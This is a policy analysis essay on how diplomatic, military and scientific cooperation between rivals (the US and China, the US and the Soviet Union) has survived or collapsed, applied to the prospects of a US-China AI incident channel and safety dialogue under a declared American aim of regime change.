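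In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and the US military shot the balloon down. China's defence minister then refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. As in 2001, military communication failed when a misunderstanding was most likely. Senior diplomats met in Munich and Vienna over the following months, and Blinken went to Beijing in June.

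China halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States on 17 July 2024, eight months after the two governments had held their first formal talks on the subject in almost five years, according to *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales* (The Spokesman-Review). The Chinese foreign ministry said that repeated arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). In September, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reported that China had confirmed that it rejected the American offer of further talks.

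Xi agreed with Biden in November that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but he was still unwilling to resume the suspended talks on the weapons themselves. Within days China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary in Laos, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The Chinese defence ministry blamed American conduct over Taiwan.

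### The break that did not happen

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest ever. Beijing imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and 10 individuals and held military exercises around the island, as Bereziuk reports in *The US has suspended arms sales to Taiwan*. Unlike in 2008, 2010 and 2024, it did not suspend anything important. Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead the following May and led to the AI dialogue.

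A second arms package, worth about $14 billion, was then awaiting Trump's approval. Beijing was delaying a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, until Trump decided, according to a Russian news report in May that cited the Financial Times. In September Chinese officials told Washington that Xi would cancel his visit if the United States approved any new sales before it, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The visit took place, and the package was still on hold five days after Xi and Trump met, the Associated Press reported in *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

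American officials had attributed the pause to the war with Iran, which was using up weapons, so it is hard to tell whether the threat worked. But the threat shows how vulnerable the AI talks are to disputes over Taiwan. If Trump had approved the package in early September, Beijing might have called off the summit at which the two governments announced the incident channel.

### Why military talks go first

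Beijing usually suspends military talks before anything else, even though the talks exist partly to prevent accidents. David Finkelstein and John Unangst of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US defence research organisation, offered an explanation in 1999. They found that American officers wanted to begin with practical contacts and build up to strategic agreement, while their Chinese counterparts wanted that agreement first. Chinese leaders saw military exchanges as a political instrument, so they could stop them to make a point.

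Beijing also loses less than Washington does when military exchanges stop. Kan describes a long debate in the United States over whether American officials have given Beijing leverage by valuing the contacts so highly. Kurt Campbell, a former Pentagon official who later shaped Biden's Asia policy, suggested in 2014 that Chinese commanders might prefer some uncertainty. In his view, they deter the United States partly by keeping it unsure of what they would do, and closer contact would make them easier to predict.

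The same could happen to the AI incident channel. Chinese leaders could suspend it in a quarrel over something else if they concluded that Americans wanted it more than they did. The channel would be safer if Beijing needed it for its own protection, as it needed access to American stock exchanges in 2022. It would also be safer if it were run by technical staff whose work attracts little attention. The surveyors of 1996 kept working through a military crisis, probably because cancelling their visits would have attracted too little notice to send a message.

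### Hostile words without a comparable act

When the first Trump administration published its security strategy in December 2017, China's foreign ministry told Washington to give up its "Cold War mentality", but China did not suspend talks in response. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis visited Beijing the following June. China reacted more strongly to a narrower measure in September 2018, when the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department and its director for buying Russian weapons. Within two days, Beijing had recalled its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponed talks between the two countries' military staffs.

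Mike Pompeo's speech of July 2020, in which he called on the free world to triumph over the Party, is harder to interpret. Two days earlier, Washington had ordered China to close its consulate in Houston. The day after the speech, Beijing ordered the US to close its consulate in Chengdu and presented this as a response to the Houston closure. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone two weeks later, and in August trade negotiators reviewed the agreement their governments had signed in January. In October, officers from the two armed forces held their first meeting on crisis communication.

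In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021. He later told the Senate that the intelligence had prompted both calls. So at least one military line worked a few months after a US secretary of state had spoken of triumph over the Party, and while Beijing was apparently frightened. But not all military contact continued, as Chinese officers did not attend a maritime safety meeting in December 2020.

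On 20 June 2023, a day after Blinken left Beijing, Biden told donors in California that the balloon affair had embarrassed Xi, and he referred to Xi as a dictator. China's foreign ministry called this an open political provocation, and its ambassador complained to the White House. But Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen arrived in Beijing 16 days later, and Biden's climate envoy and commerce secretary followed that summer. Biden called Xi a dictator again in November, within hours of the two men agreeing to restore military talks, but the talks still resumed.

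Beijing has reacted similarly to statements about Taiwan. Between August 2021 and September 2022, Biden said four times that the United States would defend the island, although official policy leaves the question open. Chinese officials protested but did not announce a suspension of cooperation over any of the remarks, and Biden and Xi met in Bali two months after the last one.

### Do acts explain the breaks better?

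*Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (2000), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, blames every interruption up to that date on US actions: the sanctions in 1989, the visa in 1995, interference during the 1996 exercises and the bombing in 1999. Beijing had an interest in presenting itself as the injured party, but the later cases fit the same pattern.

There are two reasons for caution. First, acts do not reliably cause a break in cooperation, and the record arms package of December 2025 did not. Beijing considers what it would lose, and in early 2026 it had a trade truce to protect and a US president who was unusually willing to bargain. Second, words can harm cooperation in a narrow setting. The human rights dialogue was already failing before the Belgrade bombing because Washington had decided to sponsor a United Nations resolution criticising China's record.

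A more serious difficulty is that some of the acts hurt China mainly through what they expressed. Chinese leaders objected to Lee's weekend at Cornell and Pelosi's visit because each treated Taiwan more like a country, though neither gave it weapons. Ross writes in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* that Lee's visa reversed more than 25 years of diplomatic precedent and contradicted what American officials had privately told Chinese leaders. The visa also came after three years of gradual change in American policy towards Taiwan, so Beijing may have been responding to a trend.

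A formal declaration that the United States sought regime change would be more like that visa than like Biden's remark to donors. It would reverse an assurance that Biden gave Xi and the Pentagon has since put in writing. It would also direct American agencies to act, for example by funding dissidents or spreading uncensored news in China. The evidence that Beijing tolerates hostile speeches is therefore a better guide to how it would respond to a president who insults the Party than to one who makes it policy to remove the Party from power.

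No US government has formally declared regime change in China as its aim, so there is no direct precedent. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles came close in June 1957, when he called communist rule in China "a passing and not a perpetual phase" and said the United States should do all it could to help it pass. Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing at the time, but ambassadors from the two countries had been meeting in Geneva since 1955.

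The meetings continued after Dulles's speech. They stopped in December 1957, when Washington replaced its ambassador with a more junior diplomat and Beijing refused to deal with him. They resumed in Warsaw in September 1958, during a military crisis over islands held by Taiwan. By 1970 the two governments had held 136 meetings and reached one agreement, on letting civilians return home, made before the speech. Both governments evidently wanted a way to talk even while one openly hoped the other would fall. But the two countries had no trade to lose and almost no other cooperation, so the case cannot show how much a similar declaration would destroy today.

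### How Washington ends cooperation itself

China's suspensions usually end after a summit or a payment of compensation, but American restrictions are often laws and last much longer. President George H. W. Bush suspended military contacts and arms sales after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and Congress wrote sanctions into law the following February. High-level military contacts resumed in 1994, but the law remained, and in 1996 President Clinton had to waive it before American companies could export satellites to China. Congress also used the defence law for 2000 to restrict what the Pentagon may show Chinese officers, and Chinese officers were still complaining about the restriction in 2011.

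Space research is the clearest example. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the committee that set NASA's budget, added a clause forbidding the agency to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment in its budget laws ever since. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress that an activity carries no risk of giving China sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA did this in 2023 so that scientists it funds could apply to study Moon rocks brought back by a Chinese probe.

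The amendment has discouraged even cooperation that it does not forbid. In 2013 officials at a NASA research centre in California barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that his law did not cover international conferences, and the agency reversed the decision. The officials had probably been cautious because they could get into trouble for admitting a Chinese scientist but not for turning one away.

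The same clause covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios now heads. In May 2011 an earlier director, John Holdren, took part in official talks on innovation with Chinese ministers. That September the Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from choosing who conducts his diplomacy. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, still found that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. The clause does not cover the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, but Congress could pass a similar one that does.

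### The China Initiative and the scientists it frightened

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to find and prosecute people who stole American secrets for China. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese grants or posts. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that only a quarter included charges of economic espionage and that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several of the best-known cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

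The Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly.

Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. The programme does not account for all of their fear, because anti-Asian violence during the pandemic had frightened people too.

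Philippe Aghion and colleagues looked for an effect on published work by comparing Chinese researchers who had previously written papers with Americans to those who had not. After 2018 the first group published work of lower average quality, worked with less accomplished co-authors and turned away from American partners. The effects were greatest among the most productive researchers. This setback to Chinese science is bad for AI safety, even if some supporters of the programme might regard it as a success, because governments that want to exchange testing methods need specialists who know and trust one another.

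### The narrowed science agreement

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, within weeks of establishing diplomatic relations, and renewed it about every five years for decades. It survived the Tiananmen crackdown, the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the trade war. In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, one of the two former officials who later called for victory over China, led ten Republican members of Congress in asking Secretary of State Antony Blinken to let the agreement expire. They pointed out that American and Chinese weather scientists had launched research balloons together in 2018, and that China later used similar technology to spy on American military sites.

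The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, and let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a narrower five-year version. It covers only basic research between government agencies, adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data, and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

The new agreement is evidence both for and against cooperation surviving rivalry. The two countries signed it 11 days after Washington tightened its chip controls again, and after China retaliated by banning exports of several metals to the United States. Scientists can still share data on earthquakes and influenza. But the two governments gave up cooperation on AI and some other fields, so their oldest framework for scientific cooperation does not cover AI.

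### How declared rivalry would add to these rules

American restrictions usually begin with a fear that contact helps China. Critics of military exchanges told Congress for years that the visits taught Chinese officers how to fight the United States. AI talks raise similar fears. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to catch up. American officials who agree with him will want to limit who attends the talks and what participants may reveal.

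At present a president can defend cooperation by saying that the United States is competing with China and also managing common dangers. If he announced that the aim was to end Party rule, members of Congress could ask why any agency was helping the Party with its technology. They could easily add a ban to a budget law, and few politicians would want to defend Chinese access to American laboratories. In September 2024 the House voted to revive the China Initiative under a new name, and in January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from conducting AI research with Chinese institutions. Neither became law at the time, but a declared policy of regime change would give their supporters a much stronger argument.

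Agencies would probably also act before Congress required it. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens with valid American visas from its buildings and computer networks, which went beyond what the Wolf Amendment required. University lawyers and laboratory managers make similar decisions out of public view. An exchange of AI testing methods could therefore end without either president cancelling it, if the people carrying it out stopped travelling or answering emails.

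McGuire thinks pressure and dialogue can go together. He proposes talks on safety alone and tighter export controls to widen the American lead, because he expects Beijing to accept limits on its AI only if it fears falling far behind. Beijing kept talking through several rounds of chip controls under Biden. But McGuire also recalls that the Chinese complained about those controls in Geneva in 2024, when pressure did not produce useful talks.

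A president who wanted to harden policy but keep some cooperation could ask Congress for exemptions. The 1990 sanctions law allows waivers in the national interest, and NASA has its certification procedure. An exemption for warnings about AI incidents would have few drawbacks and would protect officials who answered a call from Beijing. Congress would be much more likely to grant it before the US declared regime change its aim than afterward.

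## What US-Soviet cooperation survived

The Cold War is the closest comparison to today's US-China rivalry. For more than forty years the United States and the Soviet Union competed for world leadership, and each government at times said that the other's system should or would disappear. They still signed agreements on weapons, accidents, science and trade. Some of these lasted through the worst years of the rivalry, while others lapsed or shrank.

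### Agreements between declared enemies

In November 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Western ambassadors in Moscow "we will bury you". He later said he meant that socialism would outlive capitalism. In July 1959 the US Congress passed a law asking the president to proclaim a "Captive Nations Week" every year until all the peoples under communist rule were free. Its list of captive nations included Ukraine and other parts of the Soviet Union, as well as mainland China. When Vice President Richard Nixon arrived in Moscow a few days later, Khrushchev complained angrily to him about the law.

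Less than five months after that law, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty with ten other countries. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and it lets the signatories inspect one another's stations at any time. American observers inspected Soviet stations in 1964. The treaty shows that enemies can accept inspections, but neither country had much in Antarctica that it needed to hide, and an inspector there could not threaten the government in Moscow.

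The two countries also worked together to eradicate smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958. Donald Henderson, an American, led its decisive phase for the World Health Organization from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in 1977. During the same years, Soviet military scientists were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, and they continued after Moscow signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. This did not stop the eradication campaign, because the campaign did not depend on Soviet honesty about weapons.

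The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two more agreements. Urgent messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. They first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were going to help the crew. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose.

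In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The countries could detect most of the banned tests from outside each other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

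American and Soviet crews had harassed one another at sea for years, sometimes causing collisions. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires a few days' notice of dangerous activities, routes complaints through naval attachés, and provides for an annual review meeting.

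The same Moscow summit produced SALT I, the first treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Only two weeks earlier, the United States had mined the harbour of Haiphong in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Kupchan, in *U.S.-China Relations*, presents this as a vivid case of compartmentalisation. He thinks both governments had decided that nuclear weapons were too important to let their other disputes block cooperation on them.

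Most of these agreements date from periods when relations were improving. Ten days before the hotline agreement, President John F. Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. By 1972 the two governments were pursuing détente, a deliberate easing of tension. These cases show that ideological enemies can reach agreements during a thaw, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if Washington announced a new and more hostile aim. The 1980s are a harder test of that.

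### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar devices, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, discussed such safeguards at a public symposium in Michigan. The Soviet Union later fitted locks too, though it is uncertain how much the Americans contributed.

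The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases like this in a 2024 study of when the United States helped rivals to make their nuclear weapons safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Ding's finding that the complexity of the technology and the level of trust both mattered. An official could explain the idea of a coded lock without revealing how any particular weapon worked. More complex safety systems require specialists from both countries to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

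American and Russian specialists did work that closely in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States did not share PALs with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this to a lack of earlier contact between experts and adds that American officials feared Pakistan would keep better-protected weapons at a higher state of readiness.

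RAND also credits earlier contact for the success with the Soviet Union. This is less convincing for the early 1960s, when weapons specialists from the two countries had met only occasionally. Ding's explanation fits better, because a simple idea needed little contact or trust. By the same reasoning, a hostile declaration would harm an exchange of general AI safety advice less than an exchange of testing methods. RAND points out that a test of an AI system's hacking skills could also help train those skills, so a government would want considerable trust before sharing it.

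### What withered after Afghanistan and Poland

Détente was already failing when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In June, President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed SALT II, a second treaty on strategic weapons, but it had met opposition in the US Senate. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty and restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union.

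The Senate never approved SALT II, yet both governments said they would keep to its main limits. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president, but in office he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The United States stayed within the limits until November 1986, even though it had accused the Soviet Union of several violations. The arrangement lasted after relations worsened, and it didn't require much trust, because each country could count most of the other's launchers by satellite and could build more if the other did.

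Scientific cooperation did worse. The two governments had signed eleven scientific agreements between 1972 and 1974. Washington cut funding for them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982, as punishment for martial law in Poland, it let the agreements on space, energy, and general science and technology expire. It stopped negotiating an extension of the transport agreement after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board.

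*Treaties & Agreements*, a file of White House papers from the Reagan Library, records how far American participation had fallen by 1982. The table combines those figures with the status of each agreement around the start of 1984.

| Field | US participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | The agreement by early 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial hearts | 54% | In force |
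| Transport | 50% | Suspended after the airliner was shot down |
| Environment | 45% | In force |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, but almost inactive |
| Science and technology | 11% | Expired in 1982 |
| World oceans | 5% | In force |
| Energy | 0% | Expired in 1982 |

Cooperation on agriculture and ocean research had almost stopped even though the agreements remained in force. One reason was a US ban on high-level contacts, which left some programmes without an American chairman and reduced Soviet interest. An official wrote that Washington had "retained the cooperative structure" of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". An AI dialogue could also atrophy, despite a promise to continue it, if no senior officials would attend.

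Some of the surviving work was useful to the United States. Joint research on a Soviet ship in 1982 saved the American ocean agency about $1.25 million. An American participant in a joint project on polymer concrete used what he learned to win a contract for building missile bases. US intelligence agencies reviewed these programmes for leaks of military technology and rarely found a risk, because most of the work was in basic research, health, safety or the environment. Few people could claim that joint work on advanced AI would carry so little risk of leaking military technology.

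Scientists also found ways to keep cooperating after the space agreement expired. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress, describes three American instruments that flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet. One travelled inside a German package and the other two through Hungary, so Moscow did not have to recognise American participation. In 1983, American devices also flew on a Soviet satellite carrying monkeys, because the two countries had planned the mission before the agreement expired.

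The search-and-rescue system COSPAS-SARSAT did better still. Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to use satellites to pick up distress signals from ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite for the system in June 1982, weeks after the space agreement lapsed, and by September the satellite had helped rescuers find the survivors of a plane crash in Canada. The four countries extended the arrangement in October 1984. The arrangement had obvious benefits, involved other countries, and did not require either superpower to reveal much.

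### The navies keep meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement came under strain in April 1980, when the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed the Harlan County, a landing ship sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Some American officers wanted to postpone the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim Washington had broken the agreement and demand a new one. He also argued that the review was the right place to raise the complaint. Cifrino won the argument and the delegation went to Moscow, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

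The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing lavish social events outside Moscow. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings continued under Reagan in the same austere style. In 1981 the visiting Soviet officers saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas earlier visitors had toured New York. Navy Secretary John Lehman said after the 1983 review that the agreement had "worked very well". He cited examples of Soviet harassment that had stopped and of procedures for approaching Soviet bombers that the US Navy had changed.

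Naval officers had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and they could cut the dinners without losing anything important. The annual meeting also gave a government with a grievance a reason to attend. This helped the agreement outlast the Soviet Union. American and Russian officers held a review as late as July 2017, after Russia had annexed Crimea, though the U.S. Naval Institute notes breaks of several years.

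### What Reagan wanted for the Soviet system

Reagan was more openly hostile to the Soviet system than his recent predecessors. In June 1982 he told the British Parliament that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history", and called for a "crusade for freedom" to support democracy abroad. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians. Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research defences against nuclear missiles.

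In private, Reagan had already approved a policy of changing the Soviet system. The White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), a secret directive better known as NSDD-75, set three tasks for American policy. The first and most important was to resist Soviet expansion. The second was to promote change, "within the narrow limits available to us", towards a more pluralistic system in which the ruling elite gradually lost power. The third was to negotiate agreements that served American interests. The historian Richard Pipes drafted the directive, according to the State Department's published records. Pottinger and Gallagher apply his theory about Soviet aggression to China.

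In the directive, Reagan rejected subsidised trade because it might ease pressure for reform in the Soviet Union, but allowed grain sales. He supported balanced and verifiable arms reductions and offered Moscow a better relationship if it showed restraint. He also told officials to stop dismantling the remaining scientific and cultural exchanges and to expand those that could encourage "positive evolutionary change within the Soviet system".

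NSDD-75 is therefore a precedent, though an imperfect one, for combining pressure on a rival's system with negotiation. The directive was secret, so Soviet leaders had to judge Reagan's aims mainly from his speeches and conduct. Reagan also wanted slow change from within and set no date for the end of communist rule. An American president who publicly made it policy to remove the Chinese Communist Party would go further.

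### Words, missiles and the walkout of 1983

The most important talks of the period concerned medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed mobile SS-20 missiles that could reach the capitals of western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to start installing 572 American missiles there by the end of 1983 unless negotiators reached an agreement, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. The plan included 108 Pershing II missiles, which Moscow particularly feared because they could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

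Shortly before talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* notes that this suited Washington because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not. In the summer of 1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods. The United States would give up the Pershings and deploy fewer cruise missiles in return for sharp cuts in the SS-20s. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* explains that Nitze had exceeded his authority. Neither government accepted the deal, so the talks were in trouble before Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech.

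Soviet negotiators kept negotiating after the speech and the SDI announcement. In August 1983 the two governments signed a new five-year grain agreement, because American farmers wanted the sales and the Soviet Union needed the food. Moscow promised to buy at least nine million tonnes a year. A week after the signing, the Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. Reagan condemned the attack as a massacre and cancelled several contacts, but he kept the grain agreement and sent his arms negotiators back to Geneva.

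The talks broke down when the missiles arrived. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. In December, Soviet negotiators also declined to set a date for resuming separate talks on long-range weapons.

In a public statement on 24 November, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said Moscow had warned that deployment would make it impossible to continue the talks, and that staying in them would now only provide cover for American actions. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee gave another communist party the same reason in a confidential letter. Moscow had something to gain from blaming Washington in both messages, but the timing supports its explanation. The talks had continued for more than eight months after the "evil empire" speech and ended within a day of the German vote.

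Hostile words still affected how Soviet leaders understood the missiles. In *Statement of Y.V. Andropov* (1983), the Soviet leader said that Moscow could not ignore Washington's declared "crusade" against socialism as a social system, and he described the missiles as a nuclear foundation for that crusade. The same weapons might have seemed less threatening if they had come from a government that accepted Soviet rule. Similarly, China could see new chip controls as ordinary competition today, but as preparation for an overthrow if the US declared regime change its aim.

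Another interpretation of the walkout, in American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, attributes it to paralysis among the ageing Soviet leaders. They had threatened to leave if the German parliament approved the missiles, and would have lost credibility if they had stayed. A Chinese government that publicly promised to end AI talks in response to some American step could also lose credibility by staying.

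Soviet fear made communication more necessary even as it made the nuclear talks harder to continue. Earlier in November 1983, NATO had held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. An official American review concluded in 1990 that some Soviet commanders might have feared a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Reagan wrote in his diary in the month of the exercise that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one.

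### Cooperation without nuclear talks

For the next year there were no negotiations on nuclear arms. But in July 1984 the two governments agreed to add a fax link to the hotline so they could send maps and long documents in a crisis. The United States had proposed several improvements to crisis communication in 1983, and this was the one Moscow accepted during that time. The fax link involved no concession on the missiles and protected both governments.

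Most of the cooperation that continued in 1983 and 1984 renewed or improved something that already existed. The grain agreement replaced one from 1975, the fax link extended the hotline, and the rescue satellites were already flying. Officials could present each decision as maintenance. An AI incident channel would have a similar advantage if it was working before Washington declared a more hostile aim.

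Reagan softened his language in January 1984, when he said in a televised speech that the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war. In June he called for renewed cooperation in space and other fields. Moscow responded coolly. It boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics that summer, and Soviet officials said SDI stood in the way of any major space project.

In January 1985, the two foreign ministers agreed to open new talks on medium-range missiles, long-range weapons and defences in space. Andropov had said that Moscow would return to talks only if the United States reversed its missile deployment, but American missiles were still arriving. Moscow dropped a demand that Washington had no intention of meeting, as Beijing did after the Belgrade bombing.

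Moscow made this decision under Konstantin Chernenko, an ailing member of the old guard. Mikhail Gorbachev took over on 11 March 1985, the day before the talks opened, so the change of leader cannot explain why Moscow came back. Reagan's re-election in November 1984 is a more likely reason, since Soviet leaders could no longer hope to wait for another president. They also wanted to limit SDI, which they could hardly do without negotiating.

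But Gorbachev changed what the talks could achieve. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months without an American promise to do the same. At a summit in Iceland in October 1986, he insisted that any deal on missiles depend on limits to SDI, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. He also accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other.

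The two countries renewed their space agreement in the same year. The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* reported that a joint group met for six days in Moscow and agreed to update the two countries' 1970s textbook on space medicine. The more demanding forms of cooperation therefore recovered only after relations between the two leaders improved.

### Did pressure or reassurance end the deadlock?

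Those who credit pressure argue that Moscow gave up the SS-20s because NATO had installed its own missiles. Edward Rowny, who led the American team in the talks on long-range weapons, took this view in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He was relieved that Nitze's compromise had failed, because he believed the United States could not have won a satisfactory treaty after giving up the Pershings. Gorbachev later compared those missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. Some also argue that the arms race and SDI strained a weak economy and pushed Soviet leaders towards reform.

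The main difficulty is the delay before the Soviets cooperated. Reagan applied heavy pressure from 1981 to 1984, but three successive Soviet leaders responded with more missiles or a walkout. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, before Reagan's military build-up. Another leader could have met the pressure with more repression at home.

Historians who emphasise reassurance point to Reagan's January 1984 speech and his growing trust in Gorbachev. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, argued that Reagan had wanted to negotiate from the beginning and never aimed to bring the Soviet Union down. Gorbachev believed that his country could not make itself secure by frightening others, and he made concessions that an aggressive government would have been unlikely to risk. Kydd thought gestures of this kind could rebuild trust. When Reagan visited Moscow in 1988, he said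 that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era.

This account is also incomplete. Reagan's softer words had little visible effect for a year, and Gorbachev's willingness to take risks may have come partly from the economic and military pressure on him. Reagan also kept criticising the Soviet system. In Berlin in June 1987, he called on Gorbachev to tear down the wall, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty six months later.

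The two explanations work best together for the missile treaty. NATO's deployment gave Moscow a reason to trade, and Gorbachev was willing to trade and accept inspections. But the pressure came with an offer to remove the Pershings if Moscow gave up its own missiles, and Moscow could keep its system of government. If Washington's aim were the end of Party rule in China, Beijing would have no comparable concession to make. The INF case therefore supports using pressure to obtain a particular agreement much better than it supports declaring an aim of regime change.

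### How China differs from the Soviet Union

The most obvious difference is trade. In the Brookings debate *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?* (Weiss, Jo and colleagues), the political scientist Joseph Nye noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no economic ties, while American trade with China was worth over half a trillion dollars a year. Businesses in both countries therefore have reason to lobby for calm, as American farmers did in the 1980s. But these ties also give each government more ways to punish the other, and they are weakening. Kupchan puts trade in goods at about $410 billion, down 28 per cent since 2016.

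A second difference is the balance of power. The largest Soviet-American agreements came after each country could destroy the other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under international control, but Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast this failure with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported once both were vulnerable. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and is behind in AI, so its leaders may see limits on AI development much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. AI is also harder to count from a satellite than missile launchers are.

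China and the United States have less practice than the United States and the Soviet Union had at keeping technical contacts alive when relations are bad, at least on nuclear matters. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that after the political opening of the 1970s, China was a latecomer to the field and eager to learn from the Americans. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, rivalry had derailed official work there by July 2026, and only unofficial experts were still meeting. US-Soviet scientific cooperation, by contrast, had held up best in atomic energy.

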